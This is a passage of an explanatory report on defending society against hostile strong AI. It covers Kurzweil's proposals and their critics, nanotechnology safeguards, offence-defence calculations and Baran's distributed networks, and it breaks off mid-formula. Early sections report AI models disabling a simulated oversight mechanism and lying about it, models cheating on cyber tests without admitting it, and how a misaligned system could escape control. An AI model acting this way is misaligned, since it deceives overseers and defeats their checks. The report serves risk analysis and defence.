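# Defending society against hostile strong AI: decentralised systems, distributed infrastructure and their limits

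## What hostile AI means and what a defence must do

Decentralised defence against hostile AI is a family of proposals for protecting society from advanced artificial intelligence that acts against it. Its advocates want to spread electricity, computing, communications and protective tools across many places and owners, so that no single break-in brings everything down. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, gave the idea a definite form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, revived it in 2023 as d/acc, a programme to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. The proposals assume that efforts to make AI systems behave well, the focus of much other AI safety work, will sometimes fail.

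### Strong AI, superintelligence and hostility

Strong AI, the term Kurzweil uses, means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Today it is more often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

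Strong AI at roughly human level is dangerous chiefly because of its numbers and speed. Its operator can run thousands of copies around the clock, but each copy tries the kinds of attack a skilled human might try, so defenders know roughly what to prepare for. They are less able to prepare for a superintelligence, because it may find attacks that no human has thought of. A claim that a defence "works against AI" therefore means little unless its author specifies which kind of AI.

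Hostile AI means an AI system whose actions work against people's survival or control, whether because of its own goals or because someone directs it to. Kurzweil calls such AI "unfriendly". The definition depends on the system's effects, so a system can meet it without anything like malice. It covers three quite different situations.

One kind of hostile AI is a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals of its own. Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a model can learn something other than what they intended. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues argue that a misaligned system would need three things to escape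 human control: the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do damage. Developers largely determine the first two. Access depends partly on how everyone else builds their networks and power grids, which is where the defences in this report apply.

People can also direct a system to do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this misuse and points out that the AI may function exactly as its designers intended. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make misuse harder to prevent because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall a model after releasing it.

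A system can also do harm while pursuing a task assigned in good faith, because the harmful action is a shortcut. Researchers call this specification gaming. In one laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave cyber tasks to five leading models, that all five cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

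Grey and Segerie classify specification gaming as misalignment, which is reasonable when grouping problems by cause. It is still useful for a defender to distinguish it from cases where a system has lasting goals of its own, because the remedies differ. If a harmful shortcut comes from a badly written task, the operator can often fix it by rewriting the task. That may not help with a system that has lasting goals, since it may conceal them and resist correction.

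### What AI systems could do by late 2026

AI-assisted attacks on governments have already happened, but other parts of the threat are still forecasts. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that there was evidence of AI assistance in an attack that had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He also said that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, but not how they were counted. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) names the Canadian government and the European Commission as other recent targets. Tests give the clearest evidence of what AI can do without human help. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*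 (2026), two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off took over a well-secured simulated company network. Superintelligence is still a forecast, and so is an AI that improves itself without human involvement and so outruns human control. AISI told Burnham that this second prospect had come much closer in recent months, and that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, but it called itself "highly uncertain".

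The attack on the ministry also shows that any defence has to cope with uncertainty about who is responsible. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the authorities had not yet determined who was behind the attack when Burnham spoke. A victim sees services fail, but it may take weeks to establish whether the cause was a criminal gang, a foreign state or a system acting on a badly written instruction, and the cause may never be found.

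### Four jobs, with or without knowing the attacker

A complete defence must prevent attacks from succeeding, withstand any that get through, detect and stop them, and recover afterwards. Most of the examples below come from Bengio and colleagues.

| Job | Against a cyberattack | Against an engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | A second proof of identity at login; regular searches for weaknesses in software | Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences |
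| Withstand | Networks divided into sealed segments; backup systems that carry critical work | Filtered indoor air, so that an outbreak infects fewer people |
| Detect and stop | Continuous monitoring; isolation of infected machines | Early-warning networks, contact tracing, quarantine |
| Recover | Rebuilding from backups kept offline | Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics |

The advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave after the AISI test touches on all four. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the recommendations of Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer: taking systems off the internet if they do not need it, fixing weaknesses within hours rather than days, watching continuously for intruders, keeping critical services running while isolating compromised machines, and maintaining tested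 backups. Haigh conceded that none of this was new, but he thought it had become more urgent.

The distinction between passive protection and active defence applies to all four jobs. Passive protection makes a target harder to harm without identifying any attacker. An air filter removes natural and engineered viruses alike, and a program, if it really has no exploitable flaws, resists a superintelligence the same way it resists a teenager. Active defence finds a particular attacker and stops it. This takes monitoring, which costs money and reduces privacy, and judgement, which can be wrong and lead to an innocent party being shut down. It also has to act in time. Passive protection avoids these problems, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who has found a way round it from attacking again.

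The AISI test provides much more evidence about passive protection than about active defence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the simulated network ran automatic protection software on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Haigh therefore warned against reading the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable team. Passive protection was not enough by itself, but the test could not show whether it would be enough when combined with a capable security team.

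### Why one success can be enough

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attack compared with what the attacker spends to mount it. If a hospital has to spend ten pounds to defeat an attack that costs one, the balance favours offence. The balance differs between fields, such as software and disease, and changes as tools get cheaper.

An asymmetric threat comes from an attacker who is small, hard to find or impossible to deter, yet able to do great harm. States deter one another partly because each has territory and people to lose. A few people with a downloaded model give a state much less to retaliate against, and an AI system that has copied itself to machines in several countries may give it nothing to retaliate against.

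Such an attacker can probably succeed by trying often enough, even if each attempt is likely to fail. If each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of getting through. To hold the overall risk to 1% across those thousand attempts, the defender would have to cut the success rate of each to about one in a hundred thousand. AI makes this worse by making attempts cheap. Help Net Security reports that the newer model's median run in the AISI test cost $168.

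The formula makes two assumptions, and each suggests a way to defend. The first is that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, when in practice a failed attempt may expose them. An intruder who must take ten steps through a network unnoticed can be stopped if the defender detects any one of them. The second assumption is that a single success is a catastrophe. That may be right for a contagious pathogen, which spreads on its own after release. For an attack on electricity or communications, it depends on how much one success brings down, and the proposals for decentralisation are largely an attempt to keep that amount small.

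### Distributed is not the same as decentralised

A distributed system has parts in many places, even if one party controls them all. A million rooftop solar panels that one company runs from its own servers are distributed. No storm or bomb will destroy them all, but anyone who takes over the company's servers can switch off every panel at once. In a decentralised system, many independent parties hold control, wherever the parts are. The same panels would be decentralised if each household, or each of many local co-operatives, controlled its own and nobody could override them.

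As a toy calculation, suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into any given control system. If one company controls all the panels, the chance of losing them all is 10%. If ten independent operators each control a share, that chance falls to one in ten billion, but the chance of losing at least one operator's panels rises to 65%. And if losing any three operators is enough to collapse the wider grid, the chance of collapse is still about 7%, not much below the original 10%. How much decentralisation helps therefore depends heavily on how many parts a society can lose and still function.

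It depends even more on the operators being independent. If all ten buy the same control box with the same software flaw, an attacker who finds the flaw can break into all ten, and the risk of total loss rises back towards 10%. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Finding these shared weaknesses requires checking what the owners bought, because a map of owners won't show them.

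### Resilience, and research that helps both sides

Bengio and colleagues discuss all of this as resilience, a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. These four functions nearly match the four jobs above. They place detection mostly under absorbing a shock, and they treat adaptation separately, as the changes a society makes after one attack to be less vulnerable to the next. They argue that developers' own safeguards will sometimes fail, so society needs resilience as another layer that does not depend on those safeguards.

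They acknowledge that little is known about whether that layer works. Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but few have been seriously evaluated against AI-related harm, and their examples come from precedents that did not involve AI. Making one system resilient also does not make the systems around it resilient. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

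Funding is a further problem, because everyone benefits from resilience and each company or agency therefore has reason to leave the spending to others. AISI's grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is far larger than AISI's grants, but resilience to AI is only one of several causes it covers.

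AI can strengthen a defence. Bengio and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google tool that searches for unknown software flaws and that, by Google's account, foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Attackers can use the same kind of tool to find flaws to exploit. Bengio and colleagues also report that one study suggests offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, and that systems that help a government analyse large streams of data could also serve surveillance. Before installing an AI tool, the operator of a power station must be confident that it will not break anything, a constraint that attackers do not face. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side gains more. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so their account of what AI can do is out of date, but newer models do not supply the missing evidence about defences.

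Whether a shared tool helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on timing. A defence holds only if the defender can get the tool and deploy it in less time than the attacker needs to prepare. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is roughly how long defenders have against attackers who rely on open-weight models. A hospital that waited two months for access to a new closed model and then spent three months using it to repair its software would finish in time if the gap were seven months, but not if it were four. Defenders may have no time at all against someone who has stolen the newest model, or against the newest model itself pursuing its own goals.

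## Ray Kurzweil's defence programme of 2005

Chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* is about three technologies that Kurzweil expected to become dangerous one after another: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) and strong AI. He proposes fairly specific defences against the first two, but admits that what he offers against strong AI is mainly a hope about values.

Kurzweil expected each technology to protect people from the one before it. Tiny robots called nanobots would destroy engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI would later keep hostile nanobots in check. No later technology in this sequence would protect people from strong AI, a gap that Kurzweil (2006) called the most daunting challenge. The 2020s are more than half over and nobody has built a nanobot that destroys viruses, but AI systems can already break into well-secured test networks. Society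 therefore has to deal with the danger from strong AI without the nanotechnology Kurzweil expected to exist by then.

### Active shields and relinquishment

The debate Kurzweil joined began in 1986, when the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and worried that the copying could run out of control. He warned that tough artificial bacteria might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem. He proposed guarding against it with active shields, defensive nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators, whether they had escaped from a laboratory or been released on purpose.

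In his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy (2000) rejected such shields. Joy was a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Kurzweil's own forecasts had alarmed him. Nuclear weapons require rare materials, and governments had developed them in their own laboratories. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, by contrast, require mostly knowledge, companies develop them for profit, and their products may be able to copy themselves. Joy thought these technologies were too powerful for anyone to build shields in time, and he expected the side effects of developing shields to be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

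Joy's precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which were hard to create but easy for others to copy. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. He conceded that relinquishment would be harder to verify in fields with so many commercial uses, because an inspector could not easily tell forbidden research from ordinary work. Inspectors would need to look inside companies and computer networks, and Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy.

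In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told the US Congress that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts and that nobody could relinquish it without giving up nearly all technology. He argued that this would take a totalitarian state, and that the work would continue underground. In the book he adds that the researchers who build defences would lose access to the tools they need, while the least responsible people would keep theirs. The history of biological weapons gives both men some support. Governments renounced them, but the futurist Jamais Cascio (2004), in *Open the Future*, points to secret laboratories that defied the treaties.

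By 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed more than their reputations suggest. Joy told Kurzweil that he had never meant to give up whole fields, and Kurzweil accepted narrow bans on particular dangers, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. His example was a guideline against machines that can replicate in a natural environment, from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that Drexler co-founded. Kurzweil wanted exceptions for space probes and for a planetary immune system. The second exception is large because it would allow self-replicating machines throughout the environment that the guideline is meant to protect.

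### Defences against engineered disease

Kurzweil considered engineered viruses the most urgent danger, and his proposals for dealing with them have held up better than the rest of his programme. He wanted governments to fund a worldwide scheme that would confidentially test blood samples from random people for unfamiliar proteins or genetic sequences. He writes that public health authorities had proposed such a scheme for years but had never received enough money for it.

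The more people the scheme tests, the earlier it can give warning. If one person in 10,000 carries a new virus, and the test never misses it, testing about 30,000 people gives a 95% chance of finding at least one carrier. Testing only 3,000 gives the same chance once one person in 1,000 is infected. In a country of 60 million, the larger scheme would reach that chance at 6,000 infections and the smaller one at 60,000.

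Detection is useful only if a treatment follows. Kurzweil thought there would be too little time to develop a separate drug for each new virus, so he favoured general methods such as RNA interference, which blocks the activity of chosen genes and might work against many infections. He asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year. He thought approval of new medicines took five to ten years in the United States, and he wanted it to be faster because regulation delays the people developing a cure but not a terrorist, which is the timing condition applied to disease. But a government may have to give a preventive drug to millions of healthy people, and a rushed drug with a rare but serious side effect could harm thousands of them.

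Kurzweil cited the response to SARS, a dangerous new respiratory virus that spread between countries in 2003, as evidence that rapid defence can work. Scientists sequenced its genetic material within 31 days, compared with 15 years for HIV, and doctors soon had a test. Quarantine and face masks, both very old methods, also did much to contain the virus. Kurzweil acknowledges that SARS was not the hardest case, because most patients survived and it did not spread easily through the air. Someone designing a virus could aim for faster spread, a higher death rate and a longer period before symptoms appear.

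### Replicators that need outside instructions

For nanotechnology, the first line of defence is to build replicators that cannot copy themselves without help. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a design called the broadcast architecture. Earlier designs for self-replicating machines carried a complete set of plans on board, as living things do. In the broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many constructors, for example as pulses of pressure. Each constructor carries out each instruction as it arrives, without storing the plan. A constructor that drifts out of range can no longer build anything, including a copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle pair this with a "vitamin architecture", in which replication also depends on special materials that the machine cannot find outdoors.

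Kurzweil writes that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology. Freitas and Merkle point out that living cells already use it, since the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins as instructed. The two claims are compatible because a ribosome depends on outside instructions, while the cell contains both the ribosomes and the nucleus and so can multiply on its own. The design makes a replicator safe only if the computer that sends the instructions stays outside it and trustworthy people control it.

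That makes the broadcast architecture a highly centralised defence. In the terms of the solar panel example, it is distributed but not decentralised. Its constructors may be spread over a continent, but they all take instructions from one source, and whoever takes over that source controls them all.

It also protects better against accidents than against enemies. A hostile designer could alter the constructor to keep the replication codes and pass them to its copies. A defender could give each constructor too little memory to hold the full code, but the hostile designer could add more. Encrypted codes that expire would be another obstacle, though Kurzweil notes that people easily defeated similar protections on music files. He concludes that each safeguard works only up to a certain level of sophistication, and that defenders have to keep improving theirs.

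In a paper covered by *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler came to accept that large-scale molecular manufacturing could do without such self-replicating machines. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* gives the paper's abstract, which traces the fear to early proposals for small machines that copied themselves. Kurzweil agreed about manufacturing but expected people to build replicators anyway, for military use, for space exploration and for the immune system itself. The last reason is awkward for him, because the defence would require the technology it defends against.

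### The technological immune system

The technological immune system is Kurzweil's version of Drexler's active shield. Sentinel nanobots would watch for hostile replicators, and when they found some, the system would rapidly produce defenders to destroy them. He compares this with the human body, where immune cells multiply after they recognise an infection.

A rough calculation shows why Kurzweil thought the system had to be in place before any attack. He puts the carbon in all living things at about 10^45 atoms and the carbon in one nanobot at about 10^6, so using up all of it would take about 10^39 nanobots, or 130 doublings. At 100 seconds per doubling, the shortest time that Freitas thought possible, this takes about three and a half hours. The exact figures hardly matter, since an error of a factor of a thousand adds or removes only ten doublings, or 17 minutes. Travel would slow the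 nanobots down, because they are too small to move quickly. A swarm that started in one place would take weeks to circle the globe, and people would see it coming.

Kurzweil was more afraid of an attack in two stages. The nanobots would first spread quietly for several weeks, using only one carbon atom in every 10^15, and would then multiply everywhere at once. This second stage would take only about 50 doublings, or less than an hour and a half. Even 17 minutes before they finished, the nanobots would have consumed less than a thousandth of the living world, so a defence that waited for visible damage would respond too late. It would have to find the nanobots during the first few weeks, when they were extremely rare.

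Freitas and Kurzweil disagreed about whether the defenders would also have to replicate. Freitas proposed building factories in advance that could produce large numbers of defenders but could not copy themselves. Kurzweil thought this would be enough at first, but expected the attackers to eventually outgrow any fixed supply. The growth rates support his view if the attack gets going, because a factory's total output grows steadily while the attackers increase a thousandfold every ten doublings. But if sentinels catch the attack early, a fixed stock of defenders might be enough, and it would be far less dangerous to keep than defenders that replicate.

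Joy had objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. Kurzweil replied that people also suffer from autoimmune diseases, yet nobody would choose to live without an immune system, since they would die within weeks. He also thought a technological immune system would emerge whether or not anyone planned it, as defences against computer viruses had.

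Kurzweil's reply is weaker than it first appears. The human immune system is worth its risks because dangerous germs are already everywhere, but hostile nanobots are not, and building replicating defenders would help create the knowledge needed to make hostile ones. An autoimmune disease also kills one person at a time, while the failure of a planetary immune system could kill everyone. Evolution shaped the human immune system over a very long history of individual deaths, and engineers could not learn from planetary failures in that way.

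In an imagined conversation in the book, a character also asks what would happen if a hacker altered the defenders so that they multiplied without end. Kurzweil answers that this is possible, and that software security will decide many such questions. In Kurzweil's later account, even a system that works correctly looks like the first stage of the attack he feared, since both consist of nanobots quietly spreading through the environment. An outside observer might be unable to tell the two apart, so a country that saw a rival releasing defenders might reasonably respond as if to an attack.

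Kurzweil's main precedent is the computer virus. He told Congress that defences against viruses had been largely effective, that viruses had remained a nuisance, and that this had happened in an industry with almost no regulation. He expected people to take lethal threats far more seriously. The comparison leaves out how easily computers recover. Owners can wipe an infected machine, restore its files from a backup and download a repair that reaches millions of others the same day, but nobody can restore a dead forest this way. The cyberattack that took Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in 2026 also suggests that even attacks on computers are now more than a nuisance.

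### Where distributed technology fits

Kurzweil turned to distributed technology in September 2001, after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. In the book he lists aircraft, large buildings, cities and power stations as centralised technologies vulnerable to disruption and disaster. He recommends moving to distributed ones. He names the internet as the best example and sees small fuel cells and solar panels as the future of energy. He even predicts that people will leave the cities and meet in virtual reality instead.

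Kurzweil discusses decentralisation straight after his pages on strong AI, but his reasons for it are terrorism, accidents, waste and harm to the environment, not defence against strong AI. His list of recommendations at the end of the chapter omits decentralisation but includes stronger intelligence agencies, overseen by courts and legislatures. He also uses "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, so he never asks who would control the scattered parts, and the book contains no answer to a hostile AI that attacks through a control system they share.

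### Why he exempts strong AI

The nanotechnology safeguards rely on the machines being unable to think. A constructor cut off from its instructions stops, whereas an intelligent system could look for another way to get them. Kurzweil generalises that a greater intelligence will always find a way round the measures of a lesser one, so he believes there can be "no absolute protection" against strong AI. A year later he wrote more bluntly that there is not much anyone can do about a more intelligent system bent on destroying them.

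Kurzweil relies on the way AI develops rather than on a barrier. In an open market, he argues, companies improve their systems in small steps, and customers accept or reject each one. He also expects AI to become part of people's bodies and brains, and to reflect human values because it will be human. He concludes that the best preparation is to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes, and adds that the strategy is certainly not foolproof.

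Markets remove some bad products, but customers can reject only the faults they notice, and they have little reason to reject a system that harms somebody else. A criminal, for example, may want an AI that breaks into hospital computer systems. Hidden faults, like the cheating that most models did not disclose in the British tests, are just as hard for a market to correct. A system that behaved well until it had enough access to do damage would pass every commercial test up to that point.

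The claim that AI "will be us" depends on people merging with it before it becomes dangerous. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, still expects this merger, with brain–computer interfaces from the 2030s and mostly nonbiological thought by the end of that decade. If strong AI arrives first, it will run in data centres, and society may not be able to rely on a merger.

Much of the 2024 essay repeats the argument of 2005, including the market test and the claim about identity, but Kurzweil now gives more weight to technical research and to government. He says people should work on making AI safe and aligned with human wellbeing. He calls research on "eliciting latent knowledge" promising, which aims to make an AI report everything relevant it knows rather than what it thinks the questioner wants to hear. But he doubts that an AI's explanations will be enough, since even the best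 human Go player could not entirely follow the reasoning of a far stronger program. He also welcomes early efforts at regulation.

He is also more candid about competition, writing that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and may neglect safety as a result. This weakens his market argument, because an army in a race buys whatever gives it an advantage, and the people it might harm have no say.

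The essay ends with a call to distribute the powers of AI broadly, so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. Here Kurzweil comes closest to proposing decentralisation as a defence against AI, but his aim is to share influence fairly, not to resist attack. He notes in the same paragraph that AI strengthens people whatever their values. Broad distribution would therefore strengthen some attackers too, and he does not explain why defenders would have the advantage.

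### Does greater intelligence always win?

Kurzweil's rule is false as he states it. No player, however brilliant, can force a win at noughts and crosses against a careful child, because the game does not allow one. Some real defences similarly leave the attacker no way to benefit from being clever.

Encryption is the best example. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, so it has 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible values. Suppose an attacker could try 10^30 of them every second, far more than all the world's computers could manage together. Finding the right key would still take about 2 × 10^39 years on average, while the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. A quantum computer could cut the search to roughly 2^128 steps, but it would have to do them one after another, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion steps a second.

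This assumes that the attacker has to search for the key. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use lack a mathematical shortcut, and a superintelligence might find one that human mathematicians have missed. It would be odd to plan around such a discovery, but it cannot be ruled out.

An attacker is much more likely to bypass the cipher by tricking an employee into handing over the key, exploiting a flaw in the program that uses the key, or bribing a supplier to tamper with the device before it is delivered. Intelligence helps with all of these. Kurzweil's rule is therefore a poor guide to the security of the cipher itself, but a fairly good one to the security of the people, software and suppliers around it. Defenders can reduce these risks by giving fewer people access, running less code and buying from suppliers that do not share the same weaknesses.

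### Hibbard's alternative

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, disputed the rule on different grounds in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005). He argued that a more intelligent system will not get round its safeguards if its designers have made it not want to. As a second defence, in case some designers ignore the rules, he proposed that society put resources into AIs that comply and use them to detect and eliminate those that do not. He noted that Kurzweil recommends much the same for biotechnology and nanotechnology, calling the defences difficult but necessary, and Hibbard saw no reason to treat AI differently.

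The first proposal replaces the problem of containing an AI with the problem of shaping its goals, which developers still cannot do reliably. Researchers did not find out what the coin-collecting agent had really learned until they changed the test. In 2005, Kurzweil thought it infeasible to guarantee that future AI would hold human values.

The second proposal weakens Kurzweil's position more. His rule describes a conflict between a superior AI and inferior humans, so it doesn't predict who wins if the defenders have an AI about as capable as the attacker's. The outcome then depends on whether the defenders' AI is capable enough, arrives in time and complies. An AI with the power to eliminate other AIs is also effectively an immune system, so Joy's objection applies to it too. If its judgement fails, or someone takes control of it, it could attack the systems it was built to protect.

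Hibbard also asked whom Kurzweil meant when he wrote that AI "will be us". He expected the rich and powerful to benefit first, and feared that unregulated AI would create wider gaps in intelligence between people than exist between people and their pets. He observed that one could use the same argument to leave nuclear weapons unregulated, since they are also built and controlled by "us". He wanted democratic societies to regulate AI by collective agreement, as they do other dangerous technologies.

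### Openness, secrecy and the 1918 influenza virus

Hibbard's last charge was that Kurzweil was inconsistent, because he opposed secret government programmes to control AI but in the same autumn demanded secrecy for a virus's genome. American scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the government had published its full genome in a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) quotes him calling for immediate steps to remove it. In *A recipe for destruction*, an article for the *New York Times*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publication "extremely foolish". They argued that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon, that the virus would be easier to build than an atomic bomb because it needs no rare materials, and that releasing it could kill far more people.

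Kurzweil and Joy suggested that scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that may help explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the full sequence only with researchers who could keep it secure. They did not want to stop the research. This fits Kurzweil's idea of fine-grained relinquishment. It is reasonable to restrict a genome, which is one specific recipe, while keeping the entire field of AI open.

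That answer worked better in 2005 than it does now. An open-weight model is a finished product, so it is more like the genome than the science behind it. If a model could give substantial help to someone building a weapon, Kurzweil's reasons for withholding the genome would also apply to the model's weights. Hibbard was wrong to treat every restriction on viruses as an argument for the same restriction on AI, but he had found a question that Kurzweil's programme leaves open, namely which parts of AI are the recipe.

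Cascio wanted far less secrecy. He had debated Joy in April 2000, when Joy wanted an international body to control these technologies from the top down. Cascio answered that determined groups would get hold of them anyway, and that if knowledge alone can create the danger, it can also create the defence. He pointed to open-source software, where a few people may use the public code to write viruses but many more can find and repair its flaws. He accepted that terrorists would exploit open information, but said they already did so under the existing restrictions.

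Cascio also sketched how such a defence might work. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency was upgrading its air-quality monitors to detect some biological weapons, but analysing the samples took a lot of computing. He proposed sending the data to millions of home computers, much as the Folding@Home project already used volunteers' machines to study proteins. The network would confirm a threat quickly, and any biologist with the time and equipment could download the data and start work on a countermeasure. Government laboratories would carry on as before. This proposal is more practical than anything on decentralised defence in Kurzweil's chapter, although the network would need a way to check results, since an attacker could also volunteer a computer.

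Whether openness helps depends on how quickly people can deploy a defence once somebody has thought of it. A programmer who finds a software flaw can write a fix and distribute it worldwide in hours, though it protects only the users who install it. A biologist who reads a dangerous genome may think of a vaccine just as quickly, but then has to test, manufacture and administer it, while an attacker needs only one working batch of the virus. Cascio does not distinguish between the two cases, although his argument is strong for software and much weaker for disease.

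## The internet as a distributed network under attack

The internet was Kurzweil's best example of a distributed technology. He wrote in 2005 that nothing had substantially disrupted it, and that when a hub or channel goes down, information routes around it. Rerouting largely works when machines and cables fail at random, but it works much less well when an attacker targets the most important machines, and it does not help when every machine has the same flaw.

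### Baran's distributed network

The idea of routing around damage goes back to Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He wanted a communications network to keep working after a nuclear attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) compares three layouts. In a centralised network, every station connects to a single hub, so destroying the hub cuts them all off. A decentralised network joins several of these hub-based networks into a larger one, so it does not depend on a single point, but losing a few hubs still breaks it. In a distributed network, each station links to several neighbours in a mesh, and no station is much more important than the rest.

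Baran's terms describe only the wiring, not who controls it. One air force could own every station in his distributed network.

He measures the amount of wiring in a network by the network's redundancy level. A network at level one has the fewest links that can join all the stations, and one at level two has twice as many. In a large network, the level is roughly the number of links per station. Since each link joins two stations, a typical station at level three has six neighbours.

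Baran tested these networks by simulating attacks on an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations, each equally likely to be destroyed. He scored each network by the percentage of its original stations that survived and could still reach the largest group of survivors. If an attack destroys half the stations, the score can be at most 50%, and any further drop comes from survivors losing contact with that group. At redundancy level three, there was hardly any further drop, even under very heavy attack. Adding links beyond three or four times the minimum number brought little more benefit. But the network had a sharp breaking point, past which a slightly heavier attack made it deteriorate rapidly.

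An enemy could instead try to cut the network in two. If 32 links join the two halves, and each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target, Baran calculates that the enemy would need 288 weapons, or nine per link, to have a more than 90% chance of cutting them all. Even then, almost half the stations could still communicate with one another.

Spare links help only if the network can route messages over them. Baran compared his design with a simpler one that chooses three separate paths in advance for each pair of stations, and found that the simpler one lost far more communication. For example, if a path runs through ten stations and each has an 80% chance of surviving, the whole path has only an 11% chance of surviving, and there is a 29% chance that at least one of three such paths survives. Many other routes may still be open, but the simpler design cannot use them.

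Baran therefore proposed cutting messages into standard blocks of about 1,024 bits and letting every station choose the next step for each block. Each block carries a counter that goes up by one each time a station passes it on. If blocks from San Francisco arrive over a station's western link with low counts, the station records that link as a short route to San Francisco. When that link is busy or destroyed, the station uses the next best one. Baran called this hot-potato routing, because a station gets rid of each block as fast as it can. The network has no central controller for an enemy to destroy. When he simulated the scheme on a smaller grid, the stations began with no information about where the others were and soon found paths close to the shortest possible. They also held back new traffic when their part of the network was congested.

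### Why hubs are a weakness

The internet adopted Baran's idea of sending data in blocks, now called packets, but not his layout. Yoo (2019), a law professor, writes that its builders used a three-tier hierarchy, closer to what Baran called a decentralised network. This made sense because hubs shorten routes. In a square grid of a million stations, a message between two random stations would cross about 670 links on average. A few well-connected hubs can reduce that to a handful.

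*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) showed that the effect of hubs on a network's strength depends on how the network loses its nodes. The paper compared two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the random network, most nodes have about four links. In the scale-free network, new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many links, so a few become hubs while most have only a few links. When 5% of the nodes in the scale-free network failed at random, the average distance between the others did not change, but removing the best-connected 5% instead doubled it.

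There is a formula for how many nodes a network can lose at random before it falls apart. It uses κ, the mean of the squared number of links per node divided by the mean number of links per node (the mean degree). To see where it comes from, follow a randomly chosen link to the node at its end. Nodes with many links are more likely to be at the end of it, so on average this node has κ links, which is more than the mean degree. One of these is the link just followed, which leaves κ − 1 leading onward. If a fraction *f* of all nodes fails at random, an average of (1 − *f*)(κ − 1) of those onward links still lead to a working node. A large connected cluster survives only while this number is greater than one, so the threshold is:

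*f* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

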